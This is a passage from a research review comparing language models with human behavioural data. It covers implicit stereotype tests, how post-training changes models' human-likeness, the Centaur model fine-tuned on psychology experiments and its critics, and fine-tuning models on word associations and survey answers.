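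GPT-4 did well on direct tests of bias. When a question did not contain enough information, it responded that the information was insufficient 98% of the time instead of guessing from a stereotype. In the word task, however, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". Bai and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 with 33,600 prompts and found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. Bias was greatest for race, and larger models tended to be more biased.

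Some of the result for "black" and "white" may come from their meanings as colours, since the bias was smaller, though still present, when the labels were names of African origin. The prompt also doesn't let the model decline a pairing, and even a person who rejects a stereotype could see which pairings the list suggests. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, when prompted to reflect on its answer, immediately pointed out the bias in its own pairings. The word task therefore shows that a model has learned a stereotype and will reproduce it if nothing discourages it, but it doesn't show how the model would treat an actual person.

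A second task by Bai and colleagues addresses that question more directly. For example, the model writes short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommends one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. GPT-4 more often recommended the White candidate as the executive. The eight models again showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes, though less strongly, and scores on the word task predicted these decisions better than a measure based on vectors. But the team designed the decisions to match the stereotypes, and the model again had to assign one option to each person, so the two tasks are fairly similar.

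Newer work suggests that the gap between direct and indirect tests persists. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found no bias when researchers asked models directly, but in the word task, the models mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", whatever the language. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* found that reasoning before answering reduces implicit bias only in some cases.

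GPT-4's all-or-nothing sorting resembles the way Qwen answered "sand" to "beach" every time. If 60% of people favour one pairing, a model that always gives the most common answer will choose it 100% of the time. In this way, a moderate human tendency can become a fixed rule in a model, even if the model has learned exactly which associations people find stronger.

### Text, people and facts

Text sometimes misrepresents what people think. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) points out that simply counting which words occur together would make "nurse" more male than "quarterback". This is reporting bias again, since writers seldom need to mention that a quarterback is a man. Asking people would correct the mistake. However, word vectors also use indirect evidence and already place "nurse" closer to women.

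In other cases, text accurately reflects a prejudice that people hold, so their answers to questions will show it too. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to compare text with people's answers and, where possible, check both against the facts.

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) reports that women appeared younger than men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, although US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. Nine language models showed the same pattern. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, social categories more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with old age, with a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 categories such as "intern" and "chairman of the board".

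The researchers then asked 459 Americans to estimate the average age of people in various occupations. Members of the control group, who saw no pictures of the occupations, guessed an age 2.15 years lower when they believed an occupation was mostly female. People therefore share the distortion, and a model trained on their estimates would keep it, but census data would correct it.

Online media may also be one source of the belief. Among participants who first searched Google for pictures of the occupations, the age gap was 0.84 years wider than in the control group. Language can have similar effects. Lewis and Lupyan (2020) describe an experiment in which children were more likely to think an unfamiliar skill typical of girls if told that "girls are" good at it than if told that "there is a girl who is". If media and language help form people's stereotypes, their answers are not an independent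 check on text.

The same distortion appears when ChatGPT writes and scores résumés. Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for named applicants in 54 occupations. It made applicants with women's names on average 1.6 years younger than those with men's names and gave them 0.9 years less experience. When ChatGPT scored the résumés, it favoured older applicants, and more so if they were men. The effect was small, with each extra year of age adding about 0.04 points out of 100 when occupation and name were held constant. It could still change who gets an interview if recruiters read only the highest-scoring résumés.

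Text also appears to follow beliefs about gender and occupation more closely than facts. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) describes an attempt to predict how strongly a text-derived space associates each occupation with women, using women's actual share of the jobs together with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically female each occupation is. The ratings reliably predicted this association, and the actual shares added nothing reliable.

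Text captures some beliefs about people better than others. Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, surveyed 247 online workers about 57 identities, such as "judge", "teenager" and "thug". The questions covered 17 dimensions, including gender, race, goodness and power. They also used data from three earlier surveys, and estimated the same beliefs from word vectors in many ways. The average correlation between these estimates and people's answers was only 0.32. Text was much more accurate for gender than for race, mainly, it seems, because respondents saw larger differences between identities on gender. They placed "mother" and "father" far apart on gender, but most identities close together on race.

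With the best method for each dimension, the vectors ranked identities in the same order as people about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the most extreme beliefs, the vectors almost always matched people's order. Text therefore best captures the stereotypes that people hold most strongly and agree on most.

Where text is less accurate, adding survey answers could make a model more prejudiced. The respondents guessed on average that 42% of thugs and 47% of criminals are Black. A model that learned these figures would predict the respondents' answers better but have a worse basis for judging anyone's character.

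### Stereotypes in free associations

Free associations might seem less prejudiced than surveys, because nobody asks the participants about race or gender. Du, Wu and Lan (2019), in *Exploring Human Gender Stereotypes with Word Association Test*, looked for gender stereotypes in the English Small World of Words data. They treated the associations as a network in which a link is stronger the more people give one word in response to the other. Ten masculine words, such as "he" and "father", and their ten feminine counterparts each started with one unit of gender information, which then spread along the links:

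P\* = (1 − α)(I − αT)⁻¹ P₀

P₀ lists the starting amounts in two columns, one for each gender. T holds the link strengths, scaled down for words with many links, and α was 0.99, which lets the information spread far. The formula resembles the one for indirect paths between associations. A word's bias score is its final masculine amount minus its final feminine amount. "Building", for example, scored as masculine because people associate both buildings and men with "tall".

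They compared these scores with how much closer each word is to the same masculine words than to the feminine ones in word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia.

| | Text | Associations |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with gender shares of occupations in the US census | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Correlation with crowd workers' ratings of occupational stereotypes | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Career v. family words, effect size d | 1.42 | 0.89 |
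| Maths v. arts words, d | 1.30 | 0.98 |
| Science v. arts words, d | 1.37 | 1.55 |

Associations matched the facts about employment no better than text did, but they matched people's stereotypes more closely. For occupations, at least, adding associations would probably bring a model closer to what people believe about men and women, but not to the truth. On the IAT word sets, neither source is consistently more biased. Each set has only seven or eight words, and the first two differences in the associations could be due to chance.

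Over 11,311 words, the association scores correlated at only 0.35 to 0.38 with scores from ordinary text vectors, so the two sources often differ on which words are gendered. Some of this difference is probably noise, because most words have little to do with gender. The network also contains links unrelated to meaning, such as the one between "son" and "some", which sound alike.

This is the closest thing to a matched comparison of bias in text-derived and behaviour-derived spaces. Du and colleagues used the same gender words and tests for both, but they measured direct similarity in the text space and the spread of information through a network in the behavioural one. This difference matters a great deal, because the text space's correlations with census data and human ratings dropped to about zero when they instead spread information through networks built from the text vectors. A properly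 matched test would build both spaces the same way, from the same vocabulary, and apply the WEAT formula to each. None of the studies described here does so, and it remains unclear whether text or behaviour is more biased overall.

Stereotypes in human associations can also be used to test models for bias, rather than as a target for models to imitate. Du and colleagues used them to test two methods meant to remove gender bias from word vectors. One method reduced the correlation between the vectors' bias and the human bias scores from about 0.36 to 0.06, while the other reduced it only from 0.38 to 0.34. The result depends on the test words, though. Joseph and Morgan found that vectors treated with the more successful method had a correlation of 0.05 with people's gender beliefs about one set of identities, but 0.4 for their own set.

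### People and models on the same task

The LLM World of Words allows a better-matched comparison between people and language models, because both answered the same cues in the same format. Abramski and colleagues prompted Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku 100 times per cue, and kept 11,545 cues after cleaning the data. People gave 116,640 different responses, Llama 3 gave 105,367, Mistral 41,369 and Haiku 15,275.

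They measured stereotypes with a method similar to Du and colleagues'. A program places activation on a word such as "woman" and lets it spread through the network. At each step, a word keeps half of its activation and passes the rest to its neighbours, with more going along stronger links. The program then records how much activation has reached adjectives such as "gentle" and "forceful", and repeats the process for "man". Five pairs of gender words and 25 stereotypical adjectives for each gender give 125 comparisons per gender. The table shows how consistently activation was higher for the stereotypical pairing. A score of 0 means no bias.

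| Adjectives | People | Mistral | Llama 3 | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically female | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Stereotypically male | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.41 |

People showed the strongest gender stereotypes overall. Learning associations from more human responses would probably have made these models more stereotyped. However, the human network has about five times as many links as Haiku's, which may affect how activation spreads, even though the researchers corrected for how central each word is.

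In *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) extended the method to other groups. They activated words such as "Christian" and "Muslim" and checked whether the activation went mostly to words that people rate as pleasant or unpleasant. In the human network, "Christian" and "Buddhist" were linked to more pleasant words than "Muslim" and "atheist" were. In all three models, "Muslim" had more positive associations than in the human network, and in Mistral and Llama 3 it had more positive associations than "Christian". On this measure, making the models more human-like would make their associations with Muslims more negative.

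"African" had the most negative associations in the human network and relatively negative ones in all three models. The method can't distinguish dislike of a group from knowledge of its misfortunes, since a response such as "famine" would lower the score either way. For sexual orientation, people showed almost no bias, but the models did. Llama 3, for instance, favoured "gay" and "lesbian" but not "bisexual". Abramski and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected some biases during fine-tuning. They did not test base models, which would show whether post-training caused the differences.

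The results for political parties are weaker. With one way of rescaling the activations, people's associations linked anger, fear and disgust more with Republicans, and joy and trust more with Democrats. With another common way, they linked all eight emotions more with Republicans, including both joy and sadness. Abramski and colleagues preferred the first version because it fits a psychological theory in which opposite emotions should be linked to opposite parties. The theory may be right, but a result from an analysis chosen to fit it can't count as support for it.

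### Whose judgements

A different group of people might have produced different stereotypes. Abramski and colleagues acknowledge that their human benchmark reflects a Western view, because most of the Small World of Words volunteers are native English speakers from countries such as the United States and Britain. The negative feelings towards Republicans, for example, may be partly due to who chose to take part. Collecting associations in more countries would help, and researchers have already tried to shift models' cultural leaning by training on such data.

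Which biases researchers test for also depends on where they come from. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) notes that an American expert may not think of caste and could therefore miss a bias against certain Indian surnames. It presents a program that finds biases in word vectors without a list of groups to check. Crowd workers confirmed that most of the program's findings matched existing stereotypes. But such a program can find only the biases present in the vectors, and English text may contain little about prejudices that matter elsewhere.

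Averaging ratings can also hide disagreement. If half of a group rates "conservative" as 1 out of 10 for goodness and the other half rates it as 9, the average is 5, the same as if everyone were neutral. A model trained on that average would learn a rating that nobody in the divided group gave. Joseph and Morgan obtained about 15 answers per identity and assumed that these represent American culture in general because people agree on most such beliefs, though they acknowledge many exceptions.

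Free associations preserve more variety because researchers keep each person's response, but the analysis can still remove that variety. Abramski and colleagues dropped every link that only one person had given, which removes rare points of view as well as flukes. Pooling responses can also exaggerate agreement. If 10 people in 100 answered "nagging" to "wife", the network would contain a clear link between the words, although the other 90 had said something else.

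Even the categories in a task can hide disagreement. Guilbeault and colleagues had three workers classify the gender of each face in their main image collection, and used the majority answer. Workers chose "non-binary" in only 2% of cases, and the team replaced those answers with new ones until three workers had classified the face as male or female. That suited a comparison with census data on women and men, but a model trained on the resulting labels would have no information about the non-binary answers.

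Developers could avoid some of these losses by keeping individual responses and information about who gave them. They could also ask participants separately what they believe and what they think most people believe. An assistant needs the second kind of answer to recognise that a joke about nurses relies on a stereotype, but it doesn't need to adopt the stereotype when it recommends someone for a job. Better sampling alone won't make this distinction, because a representative sample of a prejudiced population accurately reflects its prejudices.

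## What post-training does to human-likeness

Preference data are behavioural data, because they consist of choices that people made in a task, but they record which answer a rater likes rather than how the rater would have responded. Most raters wouldn't reward a chatbot for the hasty or mistaken answers that they themselves give. Training on preference data could therefore make a model more pleasing but less like a person.

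### Raters' tastes and a model's words

Preference data may still affect which words a model uses, in ways nobody intended. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated why chatbots use words like "delve" and "intricate" so often. They took the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were common, and had a small Llama 3.2 base model and its post-trained version continue them. The post-training included training on preference data. The base model used "nuanced" less than once per million words, and the post-trained model used it 51 times. For the verb "underscore", the figures were 4 and 125. In all, 814 words were significantly more common in the post-trained model's text than in the base model's, and all but one of these were also more common than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

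To test whether raters' tastes could be responsible, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters. Participants chose between two versions of an abstract, one of which contained more of the overused words. They preferred that version 52.4% of the time. This preference was statistically significant in the main test, which treats all 4,039 ratings as independent. A second analysis allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, but Juzek and Ward compared its estimate with zero instead of 50%. Its standard error works out at about 1.6 percentage points, so the preference is only 1.5 standard errors above 50% and could easily be due to chance. The link between raters and overused words is plausible, but this experiment supports it only weakly.

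Even a slight preference, if it is real, can change a model a great deal. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, explain why. Preference training commonly looks for a model whose answers earn a high reward, meaning a score that predicts raters' approval, without straying too far from the base model. The best solution gives each answer x the probability

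π\*(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp( r(x) / β )

where π₀(x) is the base model's probability, r(x) is the reward, and β sets how firmly training holds the model to its starting point. The difference in reward between two answers is usually the logarithm of the odds that raters choose one over the other. For a 52.4% preference, this is 0.096. If the base model gave each answer half the time and β were 0.05, the trained model would give the favoured answer 87% of the time. A nearly even split among raters would become a strong habit in the model.

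The formula may also explain why post-trained models' answers vary so little. Shapira and colleagues cite Kirk and colleagues (2024), who found that reinforcement learning from human feedback significantly reduces the variety of a model's output.

### Base and post-trained models on the same experiments

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained models on a far larger collection of behavioural data. The collection, Psych-201, contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. Each entry is a transcript of one person's session, including the instructions, everything the person saw and all their answers. In one experiment, people press one key for English compounds such as "seaplane" and another for invented ones such as "bunkpunk". Many of the experiments concern learning, gambling or economic games,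 but the collection also includes word associations, similarity judgements and the risk perception data described earlier.

The team measured how probable each model considered the responses that people actually gave. The score is the average negative log-likelihood,

NLL = −(1/T) Σ log p(response t)

where T is the number of responses and the model sees everything in the transcript up to each one. Lower scores are better. Suppose 60% of people press the left key. A model that puts the probability of "left" at 60% scores 0.67 on average. A model that is 99% sure of "left" scores 1.85, because it pays heavily for the 40% of people who press the other key, even though "left" is the best single guess.

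Post-training made the scores worse in almost every direct comparison, for models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The average gap, in standard deviations (d), was 0.11 for instruction tuning (teaching a model to follow users' requests), 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for training on images. These effects are small, so the finding is persuasive mainly because it is consistent. If the scores followed a bell curve, a d of 0.11 would mean that a random score from the post-trained model is worse than a random score from the base model 53% of the time.

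The gap has also grown. These are the averages for instruction-tuned models in successive generations of Qwen:

| Generation | Gap between base and instruction-tuned models (d) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The base models also became more human-like over the same period, so the widening gap doesn't mean that pretraining is getting worse at capturing human behaviour. But the trend comes from a single model family, and outsiders can't check whether it also holds for ChatGPT or Claude because the companies behind the leading closed models don't release the base versions.

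Overconfidence, as in the model that gives "left" a probability of 99%, can't be the only reason post-trained models match people less well than base models do. If it were, post-trained models would still predict people's responses correctly as often as base models, but they did so less often on experiments with a fixed set of options. The prompt format doesn't explain the gap either. Binz and colleagues gave all models plain transcripts, and when they added the chat format that instruction-tuned models normally receive, those models did even worse.

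The gap appeared in every type of experiment but was largest in reasoning and psycholinguistics, which includes the tasks on word meaning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on language tasks because they are models of human language, and that reasoning training replaces human rules of thumb with correct answers. Developers often want that replacement, because an assistant that falls for the same fallacies as its users is less useful, even though it is more human-like. But the assistant still needs to predict which fallacies users are likely to fall for, for example when it explains a medical test result.

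### Personas

Researchers who use chatbots to stand in for survey respondents often begin the prompt with a description of a person, hoping that the answers will resemble that person's. Binz and colleagues tested this on real individuals in Psych-201 by adding a short interview before each transcript. It gave the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, any clinical diagnosis and answers to questionnaires, where available. The effect on predictions ranged from a loss of 0.02 standard deviations to a gain of 0.02, and base models benefited no more than instruction-tuned ones. Age didn't help even in experiments on child development, where it is known to affect behaviour.

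One reason may be that the transcript already contains the person's earlier answers, which are probably more informative than their nationality. Personas might help more with a person's first response. They can also make a simulated group resemble a real one without improving predictions for any individual, and earlier studies found such benefits for groups.

A person's behaviour in other tasks may be a better guide to their judgements than a demographic label. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) uses data from 601 people who took part in several experiments. Its model predicted their choices somewhat better than Centaur (described below) in all 13 comparisons, though some of the advantage may come from extra training on this kind of experiment. For developers who want to represent different people's judgements, this suggests that a label such as "Kenyan woman, 35" is a poor substitute for that person's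 own responses.

### An experiment with the opposite result

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found that instruction-tuned models are closer to people than base models are. They tested 77 open models on 128 objects from THINGS, the collection behind the odd-one-out data. Each model answered 35,000 questions of the form "Which item is most similar to lion: banjo or car?"

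From each model's answers, the team computed a space with 30 dimensions, in which objects lie close together if the model often called them similar. They then rotated, shifted and rescaled this space to fit the space derived from people's choices as closely as possible. The score is

R² = 1 − (squared distances left after fitting) / (total variation in the human space)

Larger models and models trained on more text scored higher, but many such features are correlated. When Studdiford and colleagues entered them all into one statistical model, instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of a high score. It also strongly predicted scores on a separate set of 213 emotion words. For a few model families, the team could test successive stages of post-training. Training on example answers and on preference data seemed to raise the score, while training on problems with checkable solutions made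 little difference.

The evidence is correlational, as the team acknowledges, and the scores don't simply follow general ability. Several open models outscored the far more capable GPT-5.4, and fastText did notably well despite being much smaller than any of the language models. Still, the advantage was consistent across two sets of words, which makes it hard to dismiss.

### Why the results differ

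The studies measure different things. Studdiford and colleagues drew a single answer to each question, and their 35,000 questions cover only about a tenth of the possible triplets, so they could not record how often a model would have given the other answer. If 70% of people pair the lion with the car, a model that always does so gives cleaner data for building a space than a model that varies its answers as people do, and may get a better score. The likelihood measure in Psych-201 instead penalises a model whose probabilities are more concentrated on one answer than people's choices are. This difference probably explains part of the disagreement, but not all of it, since post-trained models also made fewer correct guesses on Psych-201.

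The prompt may also have been too sparse for base models to identify what the similarity task required. It was a bare question followed by "Answer:", with no examples. Across models, scores on the similarity task correlated at 0.68 with scores on an instruction-following test. Worked examples might have helped, as they did when PaLM named the colours of objects. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, base models gave about 90% of their probability to valid answers when the prompt ended in a structured format, but less than 10% when it ended more loosely. A Psych-201 transcript includes the participant's earlier responses, which show a base model what kind of answer comes next.

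Those earlier responses may matter for another reason. Shapira and colleagues compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on predicting people's choices in games and lotteries. The table shows how often each type of model predicted better than its counterpart, excluding pairs that performed too poorly to compare.

| Setting | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
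| First round of three of these games | 88 | 130 |
| Later rounds of the same three games | 169 | 13 |
| Games with only one round | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Post-trained models predict people's choices better than base models do when there are no earlier rounds, but this reverses once a history has built up. Shapira and colleagues attribute the reversal to the difference between how people should behave and how they do. In a single round, people roughly follow game theory, and their choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, the set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. The correlation was 0.41 for the post-trained models' predictions and 0.28 for the base models'. Over many rounds, people bluff and take revenge, which raters seldom approve of in an assistant.

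A simpler explanation is that base models are better at continuing a pattern. After ten rounds, a prompt contains plenty of evidence about how a particular player behaves, and pretraining teaches models to use such evidence to continue in the same way. Both explanations fit the conflicting studies, since Studdiford and colleagues asked every question separately while Psych-201 transcripts contain long histories. Scoring only the first response in each transcript would help tell them apart. If the base models' advantage disappeared, it would have come mostly from imitating the individual and not from a better grasp of what people in general think.

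When Shapira and colleagues told the models to predict what a human would do instead of answering for themselves, base models still did better than post-trained ones in 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation. Prompts that described the player as selfish or emotional also made little difference. Post-trained models did not do worse on lotteries, however, so post-training has not simply damaged them.

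### Training a model on psychological experiments

If post-training makes models less human-like because it trains them to give good answers, training on human responses should make them more human-like. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) had already tried this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201, to create a model called Centaur. Psych-101 contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments.

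Adjusting all of Llama's 70 billion parameters would have been expensive, so the team kept them fixed and added a small correction to each layer:

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

X is the layer's input, Y its output and W its original table of weights. L₁ and L₂ are two much smaller tables, which training adjusts, and α sets how much they change the output. If W is 8,192 by 8,192, it holds 67 million numbers. L₁ is then 8,192 by 8 and L₂ is 8 by 8,192, so together they hold only 131,000. Across the whole model, the added parameters came to 0.15% of the original number. Training corrected the model only for errors in predicting people's responses, not for errors in predicting the instructions. One pass through the data took about five days on a single processor.

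Binz and colleagues then compared Centaur with the original Llama and with models psychologists had designed for particular tasks. The scores are again negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar experiment with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
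| Familiar gambling task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic problems, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

In the first row, Llama typically assigned a probability of 56% to a person's actual choice, and Centaur assigned 64%. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. Its hidden states also predicted people's brain activity during a decision task better than Llama's did, although its training data contained no brain recordings.

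The later paper on Psych-201 tests Centaur more broadly. On experiments outside its training data, Centaur's predictions improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). Post-training therefore doesn't have to reduce human-likeness, and training on human responses can improve predictions of people's behaviour in new tasks. But Psych-101 focuses on learning and decision-making, so an average over all kinds of experiment is not evidence that Centaur has become better at judging what words mean.

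### Whether Centaur relies on shortcuts

Critics doubt that Centaur's predictions depend much on the experimental tasks. Many people tend to repeat their last choice or to alternate, and a model could predict their choices fairly well from such habits alone. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, report that Centaur outperformed the psychologists' models even when it was given only the choices and not the task. When it was given the task without the earlier choices, it did worse than those models on some tasks.

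Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed parts of the transcripts for the four tasks where Centaur had done best. With only the sequence of key presses left, Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on two of the four. It beat them on all four when Liu and Ding removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial, and also when they replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time, which Centaur did not obey. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

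The last test is less damaging than it looks. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant did, and the participants in the transcripts were plainly not pressing J every time. A psychologist reading such a transcript would also conclude that the person was ignoring the instruction. The trial descriptions also reveal much of the task, for instance that someone decided whether to plant a tree with very leafy branches and how many points they got. The comparison with the psychologists' models also has a weakness, because each model used one set of parameters for everyone, whereas psychologists usually fit the parameters to each participant.

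Centaur also did significantly better with the full transcripts than with any of the altered versions, so it does use the content to some extent, though how much remains an open question. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) points out that each of the two critiques covers only four experiments, and that neither separates the meaning of a transcript's sentences from their repetitive layout. A model could use the layout to locate the choices without using the meaning.

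Binz and colleagues' results on new experiments only partly answer the criticism. Those transcripts also contain participants' earlier choices, so a model that had learned how people tend to repeat themselves would improve there too. The logic problems are better evidence, because knowing the right answer to one problem is little help in predicting the answer to the next. Marcel Binz gave The New York Times (2025) another argument, based on a study in which Centaur predicted human players' choices with 64% accuracy but managed only 35% with an artificial player whose choices had matching statistics. This suggests that Centaur has learned something specific to people, though it could still be a subtle habit in how they order their choices. Binz and colleagues had not responded to questions about Liu and Ding's findings when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* In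 that article, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute judged that the critics had not refuted the general approach but had done enough "to shift the burden of proof".

### Predicting people and standing in for them

Predicting someone's next choice is easier than producing a whole session of plausible choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task in which people repeatedly choose between two options. At first, one option pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap halfway through. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right most of the time, because people seldom switch. But when the model plays the task by itself, it will keep choosing the same option long after the odds have changed.

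Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted choices in the task better than Llama did, though those choices came from a simple learning program rather than from people. But when Centaur played by itself, it adapted less clearly to the swap, and in some runs it never adapted. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, it made far more errors than people do, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

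The two teams report different results on a third task, in which people choose between two options either once or six times. People explore more at the beginning when they have six choices, because they have time to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur, playing by itself, earned about as much as people (an average reward of 54.1, compared with 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't adjust its exploration to the number of choices left. The results are compatible, since a model can earn a human-like total without changing its strategy when people do. Measuring the change in strategy is the more demanding test, because psychologists designed the task to reveal it.

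Other critics accept Centaur's predictions but deny that they explain anything. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that successful prediction is not successful explanation and that the model behaves in wildly implausible ways under simple changes to an experiment. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that researchers should judge how human-like a system is by its mechanisms as well as its answers.

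Binz and colleagues had given an example of how predictions can nonetheless help to explain behaviour. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts had rated. The team used a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a possible rule, in which people count the positive ratings and trust the most reliable expert only if there is a tie. To find what the rule missed, they looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, and found that people sometimes sided with the reliable expert even without a tie. A revised rule that weighed both considerations fitted the data as well as Centaur did, and a reader can understand it.

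Developers of assistants do not need a theory of the mind, but they have reason to care about the shortcuts. A model that relies on a person's previous answers can predict the next key press in an experiment, but it will be little help in predicting how someone whose answers it doesn't have will react to the word "tumour" in a hospital letter.

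## Fine-tuning language models on associations and ratings

Centaur learned mostly from choices in gambling and learning experiments, which reveal little about what words mean to people. Four other teams have fine-tuned models on semantic judgements, three using word associations and one using sensory and motor ratings. As expected, all four made their models more human-like on the task they trained for. It is less clear whether the training changed anything else, and whether ordinary text would have had the same effect.

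### Two ways to learn from associations

Liu, Manandhar Shrestha and Huang (2026), in *ALIGN*, trained two small assistant models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on word associations from Small World of Words. They trained some versions on responses from native English speakers in the United States, and others on Mandarin responses from about 40,000 people in mainland China. They expected the associations to reflect culture. In their example, Americans respond to "red" with "danger" or "stop", and Chinese people with "happiness" or "luck". They held out a tenth of the cue words for testing.

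The first method trains the model to imitate people's word associations. The model receives a cue and an instruction to list associated words, and training raises the probability of the list that people produced, with the most common answers first. For "mosquito", the list starts with "bite, bug, itch, buzz, malaria" and later includes "huge in canada". Each list pools the answers of everyone who saw the cue, so the model learns a population's associations rather than any one person's.

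The second method is reinforcement learning. The model receives ten associates of a cue in random order and ranks them from strongest to weakest. Its reward is the Spearman correlation between this ranking and a ranking by how often people gave each word. For example, if people's order for four associates of "country" is nation, state, America, farm, and the model swaps the first two, the reward is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. As in preference training, a penalty limits how far the model moves from the original, but the reward comes from counts of people's responses instead of raters' approval.

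The team chose ranking after two other tasks had failed. When the models had to pick the most closely related of four groups of words, they were right nearly every time and had little left to learn. When they had to produce associations freely, they matched human answers too rarely to learn from the reward. Ranking also has a weakness. The ten words for "dislike" include "orange", "boss" and "kid refusing to eat". Probably only one or two people gave each of these, in which case their order is close to random and the models can learn little from it.

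Liu and colleagues scored the lists with Precision@K, which they describe as the overlap with people's K most common answers. For "Halloween", the human list begins with candy, pumpkin, costume, costumes and holiday. The original Llama began with pumpkin, costume, trick-or-treat, candy and ghost. Three of the five match, so Precision@5 is 0.6. The imitation-trained Llama began with costume, October, night, Leyton and pumpkins. Only "costume" matches, which gives 0.2, although "October" and "pumpkins" appear further down the human list. Most cues went the other way, as the averages show:

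| Precision@5 | Llama, original | Llama, trained | Qwen, original | Qwen, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US associations | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Mandarin associations | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

These averages look high for such a strict count, so the team may also have accepted matches with answers outside the top five. Either way, the gains are large, particularly in Mandarin, where both models started lower. Reinforcement learning produced much smaller gains on its own task, raising the correlation with people's rankings by only 0.02 to 0.03, for example from 0.24 to 0.27 for Llama on US associations.

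Matching exact words is a narrow test, since "party" and "candy" are both pleasant answers to "Halloween". The team therefore looked up the models' answers in existing rating norms. After imitation training, the pleasantness of the answers no longer differed reliably from people's in either English or Mandarin, but the answers were still too abstract. On a five-point scale of concreteness, people's English associations scored 3.64, while Llama's rose from 3.38 to 3.58 and Qwen's from 3.37 to 3.54. For the cue "emotions", people mention "tears" and "cry" as well as "feelings". The original Llama gave "feelings, sentiments, moods", and the trained version added "heart" and "face" but still gave mostly abstract words. The Mandarin results are similar but less certain, because the norms lack about half of the words people gave and even more of the models' words.

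### From associations to survey answers

The more ambitious test used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, politics, trust and family. Liu and colleagues used 221 questions that about 2,600 Americans and 3,000 Chinese people had answered. The training data contained no survey questions, so any improvement had to come from the associations or from some side effect of the training. Each model read the questions in the language of its training data, and the team treated its probabilities for the numbered options as its answers. They then computed the Jensen–Shannon distance between the people's distribution P and the model's distribution Q:

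JSD(P, Q) = √( ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M) )

Here M is the average of P and Q, and D(P‖M) = Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ/Mᵢ). The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, which the published examples imply, it can't exceed 0.83.

One question asks whether freedom or equality is more important, and 77% of the American respondents chose freedom, compared with 34% of the Chinese respondents. The original Qwen, answering in Chinese, gave freedom a probability of 83%. M is therefore 58.5% for freedom and 41.5% for equality. The two D terms are 0.122 and 0.139, which average 0.130. The distance from the Chinese answers is the square root of this average, 0.36. After Qwen was trained to imitate Mandarin associations, it gave freedom 33%, and the distance fell to less than 0.01. Llama's probability for freedom fell much less, from 93% to 83%, which reduced its distance from 0.46 to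 0.36.

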